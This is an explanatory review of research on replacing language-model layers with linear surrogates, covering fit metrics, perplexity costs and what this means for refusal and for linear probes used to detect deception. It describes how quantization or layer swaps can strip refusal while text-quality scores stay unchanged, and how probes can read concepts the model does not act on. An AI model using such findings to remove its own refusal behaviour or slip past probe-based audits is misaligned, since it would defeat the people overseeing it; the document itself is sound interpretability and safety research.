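# How much safety-relevant behavior survives when a language model's layers are replaced by linear surrogates

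## What a linear surrogate is and how to measure what it loses

A linear surrogate is an affine map that researchers fit to imitate one layer of a language model and then put in that layer's place, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The map multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. It takes less compute than the original layer and is easier to analyze, because it applies the same matrix and vector to every input. For many layers, the replacement does little harm to ordinary text prediction, which has encouraged the view that much of the computation inside these models is close to linear.

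That view matters for safety because many safety tools are linear. Auditors look for deception with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They change behavior with steering vectors, which they add to those activations while the model runs. If a model still refuses harmful requests after a linear map replaces a layer, linear tools have a fair chance of capturing what produces the refusal. If refusal depends on the part of the layer that no linear map can imitate, the altered model could predict text as well as before but no longer refuse those requests.

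As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that replaces a layer of a safety-trained model with the linear map that best approximates it and compares refusal counts, or a deception detector's performance, before and after. Any conclusion about how linear replacement affects safety is therefore partly an inference from related experiments. Some of these replace layers but measure only text prediction, while others measure refusal but change the model in a different way. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, measures refusal after transplanting MLP weights.

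### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a running vector for each one. This vector is the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (also called a feed-forward network or FFN), which acts on each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

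r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where r is the residual stream after block i, a the attention output and m the MLP output. After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a curved function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, points out that without σ the two matrices would combine into a single affine map. All of an MLP's nonlinearity therefore comes from σ, and the practical question is how much of σ's curve a trained layer uses. Blocks also contain normalization steps, which are nonlinear because they rescale the vector by its own size.

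### Fitting the surrogate and scoring the fit

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, splits an MLP g into two parts:

g(x) = Wx + b + ρ(x).

Wx + b is the surrogate. The leftover ρ(x) is the nonlinear residual, which despite the name has nothing to do with the residual stream. To find W and b, a researcher runs the model over some calibration text, records the layer's input xᵢ and output yᵢ at every token, and picks the W and b that minimize

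Σ ‖yᵢ − Wxᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖².

This is ridge regression. The λ term penalizes large entries in W, and with λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares, which Whipp uses. The exact solution is Wᵀ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY and b = ȳ − Wx̄, where the rows of X and Y are the inputs and outputs with their means, x̄ and ȳ, subtracted. Balogh sets λ to 0.01 and fits on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

Solving for the surrogate exactly is better than training it by small gradient steps, which converge very slowly because inputs to these layers vary enormously along a few directions and hardly at all along others. On one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Whipp got an apparent R² of 0.25 after 3,000 steps, which would suggest the layer is strongly nonlinear. The exact fit reached 0.95, so the layer is nearly linear.

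R² is the share of the layer's output variance that the surrogate reproduces on held-out text:

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

with ŷ the surrogate's output and ȳ the layer's average output. A score of 1 is a perfect copy. A score of 0 is no better than always returning the average, a replacement known as mean ablation. Output coordinates with large variance dominate the sum, so a high R² can hide a poor fit nearly everywhere else: Whipp reports a GPT-2 layer with an R² of 0.996 whose median output coordinate scores 0.16.

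The surrogate is also the best one only for its calibration text. Different text gives a different W, and so a different residual. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) describes how to derive the approximation from the layer's weights without any text, but the derivation assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, so the approximation depends on that assumed distribution instead.

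The usual second check is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the token that comes next. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers put the surrogate into the running model and measure how far perplexity rises. A surrogate can have a high R² and still raise perplexity a lot. In one small Llama-style model, Whipp found a layer with an R² of 0.96 whose replacement added 76 points of perplexity, presumably because every later layer builds on the small error.

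Good prediction does not guarantee safe behavior either. The clearest evidence comes from quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision rather than replacing its layers with linear surrogates. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quantized copies of six models with their originals. In nine copies, the text-quality score stayed within two points of the original or improved, but the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Comparing refusal directions would not have revealed the problem. The refusal direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and its cosine similarity with the original was above 0.97 in every quantized copy where Kadadekar measured it.

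### Three different claims about linearity

People who call a language model "linear" may mean any of three things. Linear readout means that a probe can detect a concept from a weighted sum of activations. Linear computation means that a layer's output is close to an affine function of its input, and R² measures how close. Linear response means that doubling a vector added to the residual stream doubles the change in behavior. These meanings are easy to confuse, but none implies either of the others.

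A linear probe can read a feature that the model computed nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe on one of its middle layers distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. But which pieces flip in Othello depends on the whole arrangement of the board, so no affine function of the move list could have produced that answer. Conversely, a layer can be affine even when a linear probe can't read a concept from its output. Suppose the residual stream holds two yes/no features and the concept of interest is "exactly one of them is true". No weighted sum of the features with a single cutoff can detect that concept, and passing them through an affine layer doesn't change this.

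Linear response to an added vector depends on every computation downstream of it. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, but the essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the vector also changes the input and output of every later MLP and normalization step, so the change at the end is not a simple function of the vector. This would remain true even if one layer in the middle were exactly linear.

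A straight-line response also doesn't show that the layers are linear, since any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. Published response curves vary. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly straight lines for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all five moral categories. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), on steering a model toward short or long time horizons, finds an S-shaped curve. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the target trait rises with steering strength, peaks at low to moderate values and then declines. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the one or two neurons that carry much of a true/false verdict in each of four models. The contributions of later components changed almost linearly within the neurons' natural range and leveled off beyond it. The shape of a curve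 may therefore depend on the strength of the intervention, which could explain some of the differences between these papers.

A concept that is easy to read from a model's activations may still be hard to use for changing its behavior. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation forms from whether the model uses it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the difference in three models. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, where AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering along the difference between the two classes' average activations, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe direction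 steered about as well as the average difference, so the gap depends on the concept.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar inside a single truth probe. They broke the probe into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions plus an error. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe but little in the model's output flipped 6% of true/false answers, while removing the same number of features that mattered to both flipped up to 27%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects and describes middle-layer activations that drive the answer even though probes can barely read the count from them.

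### Behavioral loss

Since R² and perplexity can both miss a change in behavior, the behavior needs a score of its own. Behavioral loss is the share of a layer's contribution to a behavior that disappears when the surrogate replaces the layer:

behavioral loss = (full − surrogate) / (full − mean-ablated).

The terms in the formula are the same measurement, such as a refusal rate, taken on three versions of the model. Suppose the intact model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the model with the surrogate refuses 80%, and the mean-ablated model, with the layer's output fixed at its average, refuses 60%. The layer was responsible for 35 points of refusal and the surrogate lost 15 of them, so the behavioral loss is 15/35, or 43%. Ignoring the mean-ablated model and dividing by 95 instead would give a loss of only 16%. The formula is one minus the faithfulness score that Arora et al. and others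 use to judge whether a small part of a model accounts for a behavior.

The ratio breaks down when ablating the layer changes almost nothing, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the refusal rate is 95% with the original layer, 93% with the surrogate and 94% with the layer ablated, the formula gives a loss of 200%, which is noise. The layer may still contribute to refusal even when the denominator is small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that another attention layer can compensate for an ablated one. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is already in place before the ablation. They examined 81 later components, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for true and false, and found that 52 of them worked against the neurons that carried the true-or-false verdict. Weakening those neurons' signal also weakens the opposition to it, so the answer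 changes less than the neurons' real contribution would suggest.

The floor also depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports lower faithfulness scores from replacing activations with those from other prompts than from replacing them with averages. Even the number of prompts averaged changed the result. Behavioral losses for two layers are therefore comparable only if they share an ablation method and a dataset, and reporting the three raw rates next to the ratio is safer.

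A refusal rate on harmful requests also doesn't measure whether the model still answers harmless ones. In the example above, a surrogate that made the model refuse everything would score (95 − 100)/35, a loss of −14%, which looks like an improvement. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures both over-refusal, the rate at which a model declines harmless requests, and harmful compliance, the rate at which it produces unsafe content. The most revealing harmless requests are those that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

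### A rare conjunction

A toy calculation shows how a surrogate can have an excellent R² and almost no refusal left. Let one output of a layer be

y = z + 5ab.

Here z is a linear function of the input with mean 0 and variance 1. The features a and b, for example "asks for instructions" and "concerns a weapon", are each 1 when true and 0 when false. They are independent of z and of each other, and each is true 3% of the time. The product ab is 1 only when both are true, which happens for 9 inputs in 10,000.

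The term 5ab has a variance of about 0.022, against 1 for z, so a surrogate that copied z and ignored 5ab would already reach an R² of about 0.98. The best linear fit does barely better. It approximates ab by 0.03a + 0.03b − 0.0009, which is 0.059 when both features are true, so the surrogate supplies about 6% of the term on the inputs where the term matters. It leaves out 5(a − 0.03)(b − 0.03), and no choice of W can recover any of that from this calibration data.

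Refitting the surrogate on text where each feature is true half the time changes the best approximation of ab to 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25. This supplies 75% of the term when both features are true, but it also adds 25% of the term's full value when only one is true. To convert these values into refusals, we assume that z is normally distributed and that the model refuses whenever y exceeds 2.5.

| | Original layer | Surrogate, ordinary text | Surrogate, balanced text |
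|---|---|---|---|
| Value in place of 5ab, both true | 5 | 0.30 | 3.75 |
| Value in place of 5ab, one true | 0 | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| R² on text like its calibration data | – | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Refusals, both true | 99% | 1% | 89% |
| Refusals, one true | 1% | 1% | 11% |

Mean ablation would bring refusals to zero in this setup, so the behavioral loss is about 99% for the surrogate with an R² of 0.98 and about 10% for the one with an R² of 0.73. But the second surrogate also refuses about one in nine of the inputs where only one feature is true, the toy counterpart of the python question. On ordinary text, its output is too high or too low by 1.25 on every input, and its R² is about −0.5, which is worse than always returning the layer's average output.

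Real layers have hundreds or thousands of inputs and outputs, and it is an open question how much refusal in a real model resembles a product of two rare features. If it does, the choice of calibration text matters a great deal, because a sample of 10,000 ordinary tokens, the size Balogh used, would contain only about nine cases where both features are true.

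## Replacing a single MLP with a linear map

Two papers from 2026 measure the effect of replacing one MLP with a linear surrogate. Balogh mainly measures the damage to text prediction, and Whipp mainly measures how much of the MLP's output the surrogate reproduces. Their results seem to conflict. Balogh finds that replacing an MLP in the middle layers of GPT-2 models does little damage to text prediction, while Whipp finds that the middle layers of a GPT-2 model are strongly nonlinear. Both papers use small base models, which were trained to predict text but had no safety training.

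### What a swap costs in perplexity

Balogh tested two GPT-2 models and four from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. Balogh replaced one layer at a time with the surrogate and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text not used to fit it. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Parameters | Layers tested | Cheapest swap | Costliest swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
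| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 of 36 | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513.2% |

Replacing any single MLP in GPT-2 Large with a linear map raises perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the MLP in any one of layers 7 to 15 raises perplexity by less than 4%, but replacing the one in layer 0 makes it about six times as high. The paper says that every model has middle layers where the increase is below 4%. Its figures for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B don't support this, though some layers it did not test may fall below 4%.

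Within the Pythia family, the median degradation falls as the models grow. At layer 0 it rises, from 27% in Pythia-1B to 513% in Pythia-2.8B. The layer 0 figure for GPT-2 Large is only 1.8%. Balogh suggests that the families differ because of the order of operations inside a block. In GPT-2, attention runs first and the MLP receives its result. In Pythia, the two run in parallel on the same input, so the MLP may have to do more of the computation itself. This is plausible, but the families also differ in how they encode word position and in their training data, and no experiment here separates these causes.

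A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't report how much mean ablation of the same layers would raise perplexity. Without that baseline, a small increase from the surrogate could mean that it copies the MLP well or that the MLP hardly matters for this text. Balogh writes that the surrogate captures more than 96% of the MLP's effect in the middle layers, a figure that seems to come from perplexity increases below 4%. But if removing an MLP raised perplexity by only 5%, a surrogate that raised it by 2% would have recovered about 60% of the MLP's contribution.

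### Most of the cost falls on a few tokens

The average also hides how unevenly the damage falls. For each token, Balogh computed

δ = loss with the surrogate − loss with the MLP,

where the loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ is 0.003 and the 95th percentile is 0.45. For a typical token, then, the swap lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 0.3%. For one token in twenty, it lowers that probability by more than a third.

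The worst 5% of tokens add at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 to the average δ. Replacing layer 12 raises perplexity by at most 2.5%, so the average δ is at most about 0.025. Nearly all of the average δ therefore comes from the worst 5% of tokens, and the positive and negative values on the rest roughly cancel.

Balogh then trained a gate that chooses between the surrogate and the MLP at every token. The gate is a logistic regression on the MLP's input vector, trained to choose the surrogate for tokens whose δ is at or below the median. It identifies these tokens poorly, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.61. Even so, in the GPT-2 models it sends 25 to 56% of tokens to the surrogate while perplexity rises by less than 1%. At 4 of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, perplexity falls, by at most 0.10%.

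A poor classifier can keep degradation under 1% in layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium because most of its mistakes do little harm. A gate that sent a random 40% of tokens to the surrogate would cause roughly 40% of the degradation that comes from sending every token there, or 0.6 to 1.0% in those layers. The actual gate does somewhat better than random selection, but it can't reliably identify the tokens that need the MLP, which it would have to do to keep the nonlinear computation only where it matters.

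### Context or token?

Balogh found that thirteen features of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in δ. This suggests that a list of words that always need the MLP could not replace the gate. An early correlation between the gate's decisions and function words such as "the" and "of" did not hold up.

In the most direct test, Balogh listed 221 tokens whose average δ at layer 12 exceeded 0.05 on one set of Wikipedia articles, then measured the same tokens on other Wikipedia articles and on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels. On the other Wikipedia articles, 149 of the tokens appeared often enough to compare. Of these, only 47 still exceeded the threshold, and for 40 the surrogate did better than the MLP. The correlation between the old and new averages was 0.041 on Wikipedia and −0.062 on LAMBADA.

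Balogh concludes that context decides where nonlinearity is needed. A second experiment is consistent with this but can't separate the effect of context from that of the token. At the last layer, a gate that sees only what earlier layers have added to the token's vector reaches an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.609 for the full gate and 0.567 for a gate that sees only the token's embedding, but a gate that sees only the token's broad type reaches 0.607. The word-list test is better evidence. It shows that such lists don't transfer, but it supports the claim that the token itself is irrelevant less firmly, because some of the averages rest on as few as ten occurrences of a very skewed quantity, and choosing tokens for their high averages also selects some that are high by chance.

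In a companion paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) identified seven neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small that are active on most tokens, and grouped tokens by how many of the seven were active. Deleting the MLP's output raised perplexity by 43.3% on the 2.3% of tokens where none was active, and by 10.1% where all seven were. Because this experiment deletes the MLP instead of replacing it with a surrogate, it measures the effect of the MLP as a whole. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but Balogh checked neurons with the same index numbers, which are unrelated across models, so this is little evidence for or against a similar pattern in those models.

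*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers independent evidence that MLPs are strongly nonlinear in rare cases. It uses sparse autoencoders to describe an MLP's input and output as lists of features, then measures how each output feature depends on each input feature. Most of these relationships (88%) are linear. But in about 2.5% of samples, the local slope is close to zero even though changing the input feature changes the output feature a great deal, so a linear estimate made at that point would miss the connection.

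### How much of the output a surrogate reproduces

Whipp measured R² for every MLP in three twelve-layer models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and llama-160m, which uses the Llama architecture. The text again came from Wikipedia.

| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
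| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These values come from the exact fit. On layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, the gradient-trained map described earlier would have needed about 50,000 steps to match it.

GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function, but their profiles are very different. Replacing the layer 1 MLP adds 1.1 points of perplexity in GPT-2 and 63 in Pythia. Whipp concludes that training, not architecture, determines how linear an MLP is. The comparison rules out the activation function as the explanation, but not the parallel layout of Pythia's blocks, which Balogh blames. Two models are too few to decide between training and layout.

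The R² profiles barely change with the text. Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and the R² values correlated with the Wikipedia ones at 0.95 to 0.99. Whipp fitted new maps for each text, so although the same layers are nearly linear across texts, the same matrix may not work for all of them. When Balogh replaced four layers of GPT-2 Medium at once with maps fitted on Wikipedia, perplexity rose by 18% on Wikipedia text and 37% on LAMBADA.

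### What the surrogate leaves out

The nonlinear residual might have a simple form, most obviously a product of two features, such as the conjunction in the earlier worked example. Whipp tested this by freezing the best linear map and adding a bilinear term, which is a sum of 16 products, each of two weighted sums of the inputs. If such products made up most of the residual, R² would rise most in the least linear layers.

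It rose by a median of less than 0.01 across the 36 layers, and by at most 0.13. The gain was almost uncorrelated with the size of the residual (r = 0.004). Even llama-160m, whose MLPs explicitly multiply two signals together, showed little improvement in most layers. In Balogh's companion paper, which examined the tenth of tokens with the largest residuals in GPT-2 Small, polynomials of degree two to seven explained at most 6% of the residual's variance at layer 9 and 26% at layer 11. Polynomials do fit some MLPs well. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the output variance of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

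The bilinear term improved perplexity much more than R². In llama-160m, replacing the layer 0 MLP raised perplexity by 76 points without the term and by 43 with it, although the term raised R² by only 0.002. At layer 3, the term reduced the perplexity increase from 40 points to 12.

The test also provides little evidence about rare conjunctions. Whipp trained the bilinear term to reduce average squared error on ordinary text, and a rare product contributes little to that average, as in the worked example. With only 16 pairs available, training would probably use them for something more common. The negative result applies to most of the residual, which could still contain a rare product of two features.

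### Low R² and cheap swaps

Linear maps fitted to the MLPs in layers 5 to 9 of GPT-2 Small have an R² between 0.22 and 0.40. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in any one of layers 2 to 15 with a linear map raises perplexity by at most 2.5%. These are different models, and neither paper reports R² for GPT-2 Medium. But both results could hold for a single model, because R² measures the linear map's error relative to the variance of the MLP's output. If the MLP adds little to the residual stream, the linear map can miss most of that variance without much effect on the model's prediction.

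In GPT-2 Small, the layer with the lower relative error can have the higher absolute error. Layer 11 is much more linear than layer 8 by the R² values above (0.71 against 0.22), but its surrogate has almost twice the absolute error. Balogh measured the average length of the nonlinear residual as 44.1 at layer 11 and 22.8 at layer 8.

The damage also depends on what later layers do with the error, which may be why replacing layer 0 of llama-160m does so much harm despite the surrogate's high R². By contrast, Whipp's surrogates for two layers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, had an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07, yet swapping in either one raised perplexity by just 2.9 to 5.1 points from a baseline of 19.8, or 15 to 26%.

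Both papers test Pythia-160M, but their results agree only in part. Balogh finds that replacing layer 2 raises perplexity by 118%, or about 53 points, close to the 56 that Whipp reports. For layer 0, however, Balogh reports a rise of 17%, or about 8 points, while Whipp reports 52 points. The papers use different text samples and slightly different fitting methods, but neither difference explains a gap of that size. The perplexity increase from replacing any one layer is best treated as uncertain until someone repeats the measurement.

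### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Nobody appears to have repeated these single-MLP measurements on a large instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests). The closest experiments change many layers at once. In *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the activation function in Falcon-7B's MLPs with a fitted straight line, and accuracy at predicting the last word of LAMBADA passages fell from 75% to zero.

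Their remedy works much like the gate, but on each neuron separately. About 65% of a neuron's inputs fall within a fifth of its range, so Hu and colleagues approximated the neuron with a straight line over a common range like this and used a small predictor to flag inputs outside it for exact computation. Most of the computation could be approximated this way, but the model was useless without exact computation for the remaining inputs. With the MLPs compressed by 70%, Falcon-7B returned to 74%, while the instruction-tuned BLOOMZ-7B1 dropped from 56% to 49%.

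In *From Layers to Submodules*, Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026) replaced a quarter of the MLPs and attention layers in ten models with fitted linear maps. The five instruction-tuned models kept 84.6% of their accuracy on standard tasks. Scale may also help. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that linear models of how the last token's vector changes from block to block fit better as GPT-2 grows from Small to Large. However, this fit doesn't measure how much replacing an MLP degrades a model, and the result doesn't show that rare exceptions disappear with size.

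### Could safety behavior sit in the tail?

The models in the two main studies had not been trained to refuse, so we can only infer from these results that a swap could remove refusal without visibly changing perplexity. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a point where the model would begin a refusal with 90% probability, and the surrogate raises the loss there by 5. The probability of refusing drops to 0.6%, but average loss rises by only 0.0005 and perplexity by 0.05%, about an eighth of the smallest increase in the table of swaps. Even that small rise would not appear in perplexity measured on Wikipedia, which contains hardly any harmful requests.

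In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models represent instructions. They copied activations from the end of an instruction into a run that lacked the instruction. Copying at two layers together favored the correct answer by more than the sum of the effects at each layer alone. The instructions are nonetheless linearly separable in the activations. If refusal works in a similar way, a probe could still detect a harmful request after replacing an MLP with a linear map had disrupted the model's refusal. The same interaction appears in base models, however, so safety training did not create it.

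However, the tail that researchers have inspected looks mundane. The tokens that depend most on the last MLP of GPT-2 Small are words such as "a", "the" and "to". Nothing shows that safety-relevant tokens are overrepresented in this tail, and safety training may encode refusal mostly in the part of an MLP that a linear map copies well, or largely outside the MLPs. An easy test would be to compare δ on the first words of a chat model's replies to harmful requests with δ on ordinary replies.

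## Replacing whole blocks, several blocks and attention

A whole block is harder to replace with a linear surrogate than a single MLP is, because attention uses information from earlier tokens and the surrogate receives only the current token's vector. The surrogate can approximate that information only if it is linearly predictable from that vector.

Early results suggested that linear approximations can work fairly well. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted matrices that map a token's vector at one layer of GPT-2 or BERT to its vector at a later layer, skipping the layers between. Jumping from the early layers of a 48-layer GPT-2 to its final layer reproduced the model's top prediction 28 to 45% of the time. They also approximated attention, MLPs and normalization separately, and approximating attention did the least harm.

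### Why linearity scores reach 0.99

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) reported linearity scores near 0.99 for blocks in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. The score measures how well a single matrix can turn the vectors entering a block into the vectors leaving it, and is essentially an R² for the whole residual stream.

But the stream leaving a block is a copy of the incoming stream x plus the block's update f(x), and a linear map can copy x perfectly. The squared error is therefore the same whether the map predicts x + f(x) or only f(x). What changes is the variance in the denominator:

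1 − score = (1 − R²) × Var(f) / Var(x + f),

where R² is for the update alone. If the update has 2% of the outgoing stream's variance, a block with an R² of 0.5 gets a score of 0.99, and a block whose update is completely unpredictable still gets 0.98. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that real updates are indeed small compared with the stream, and that scores dropped considerably once they subtracted the copy.

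With the copy subtracted, they also compared the linearity of seven models before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. Linearity rose in all 28 cases, although it had fallen during pretraining. One task was reward modeling, in which a model learns to score responses, using Anthropic's helpfulness data. The increase ranged from 0.038 in GPT2-XL to 0.194 in Llama2-7B.

This is mildly encouraging for linear safety tools, since training on human preferences did not make the blocks less linear. But it is weak evidence about refusal, because a reward model produces a score instead of a reply, and the data concerned helpfulness, not when to refuse. Fine-tuning on yes/no reading questions raised linearity much more in the three OPT models (by 0.22 to 0.38, against about 0.06 for reward modeling), so the effect may come from training on almost any narrow task. Average linearity can also rise while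 a few tokens remain strongly nonlinear. Some layers of OPT-1.3B had a long tail of large errors, and Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that rare features on a few tokens strongly influence behavior.

### One block, then five

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026), who works at the company fraQtl AI Research, fitted linear surrogates to each block's update alone in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral, R² rises from 0.17 in the first block to 0.45 in block 5, 0.58 in block 15, 0.64 in block 25 and 0.93 in block 31, the last. In GPT-2, R² is about 0.95 throughout.

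The GPT-2 figure is hard to reconcile with Whipp's finding that the same model's middle MLPs are strongly nonlinear. The formula may explain part of the gap. Salfati divides by the total squared size of the update without first subtracting the update's average, so predicting the average alone raises a surrogate's score. The Mistral figures have a different weakness, which is that the fit uses only two tokens per input dimension (8,192 tokens for 4,096 dimensions).

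Replacing Mistral's last block with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71. Salfati gives the intact model's perplexity as 11.32 in another experiment, so the rise is about 15%. Fixing the output of that block's MLP at its average, while leaving its attention intact, raised perplexity by 4.51. Replacing the whole block with a linear map therefore did less damage than mean ablation of its MLP alone. Balogh's results lack this kind of comparison.

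Over five successive block replacements, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151 points. The paper does not specify which of the two models this run used.

Salfati blames accumulated error and shifted inputs. To see how error accumulates, let h be the vector that would normally enter the second replaced block, and let e be the error left by the first surrogate. The original block would add Wh + b + ρ(h), where ρ is the nonlinear residual. The surrogate receives h + e and adds W(h + e) + b. The error after the second block is then

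e′ = (I + W)e − ρ(h).

When two blocks are replaced, the residual stream carries the first surrogate's error *e* forward in full, and the second surrogate, whose weight matrix is *W*, adds the product *We* to it. The second surrogate also omits the nonlinear part of its block's output. These errors can partly cancel by chance, but nothing in the model corrects them.

The inputs also shift. W, the best matrix for vectors like h, may be a poor one for vectors like h + e. Later intact blocks have the same problem, because they were trained on the original stream. A small error can push one of their inputs into a region where the block behaves quite differently.

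A model can still work after more than five blocks are replaced. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) removed a run of adjacent blocks and fitted one linear map to bridge the gap. Llama 2 7B, compressed by 25%, kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score without retraining. Using a single map for the whole run introduces one error instead of several that accumulate from block to block. The researchers also chose the run whose input and output vectors were most alike, which probably helped.

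The 92.5% average somewhat overstates how well the method preserves performance, because it includes a three-way inference test on which the model scored 33%, the rate of guessing, both before and after. Results on other tests varied widely. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, slipped from 46.8% to 46.4%, while accuracy on a Chinese idiom test fell from 41.6% to 25.2%.

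In *SHIFT-LLM*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave each removed block its own surrogate. They fitted all the surrogates on activations from the intact model, so the later ones were not trained on inputs containing the earlier ones' errors. The table shows results with a quarter of the blocks removed. "Last blocks first" removes blocks from the end of the model backwards but keeps the final one, and "least change" removes the blocks that change the residual stream's direction least.

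| Model and choice of blocks | Accuracy: intact | Accuracy: removed | Accuracy: surrogates | Perplexity: removed | Perplexity: surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, last blocks first | 71.0 | 43.3 | 59.1 | 1,179 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, least change | 71.0 | 57.2 | 61.6 | 162 | 34 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, least change | 65.5 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 147 | 55 |
| Vicuna-7B, last blocks first | 66.8 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 44 | 71 |

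The surrogates usually worked better than removing the blocks outright, but in Vicuna they worked worse. Bahri and colleagues suspect that the updates of those blocks were too complex for a map that processes each token separately. In Qwen, the surrogates cut perplexity by nearly two thirds but raised accuracy by less than one point, so a large improvement in text prediction can barely change task accuracy.

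The two Llama rows also show how much a recovery ratio depends on its floor. Surrogates recovered 57% of the lost accuracy in the first row and only 32% in the second, yet the second model ended up more accurate because its blocks had contributed less to accuracy to begin with.

### Variance and importance

Salfati also tested whether the directions of greatest variance, which dominate a least-squares fit, are the ones that matter. The test used principal component analysis to rank the directions of GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 by how much the activations vary along them, and kept only the top-ranked directions.

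| Directions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Losing a thousandth of the variance tripled perplexity. Salfati compared the 128 directions of greatest variance in a middle block of Mistral with the 128 that best predict the last block's output, and found a 4% overlap. Two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, so choosing directions by variance was hardly better than chance at finding the predictive ones.

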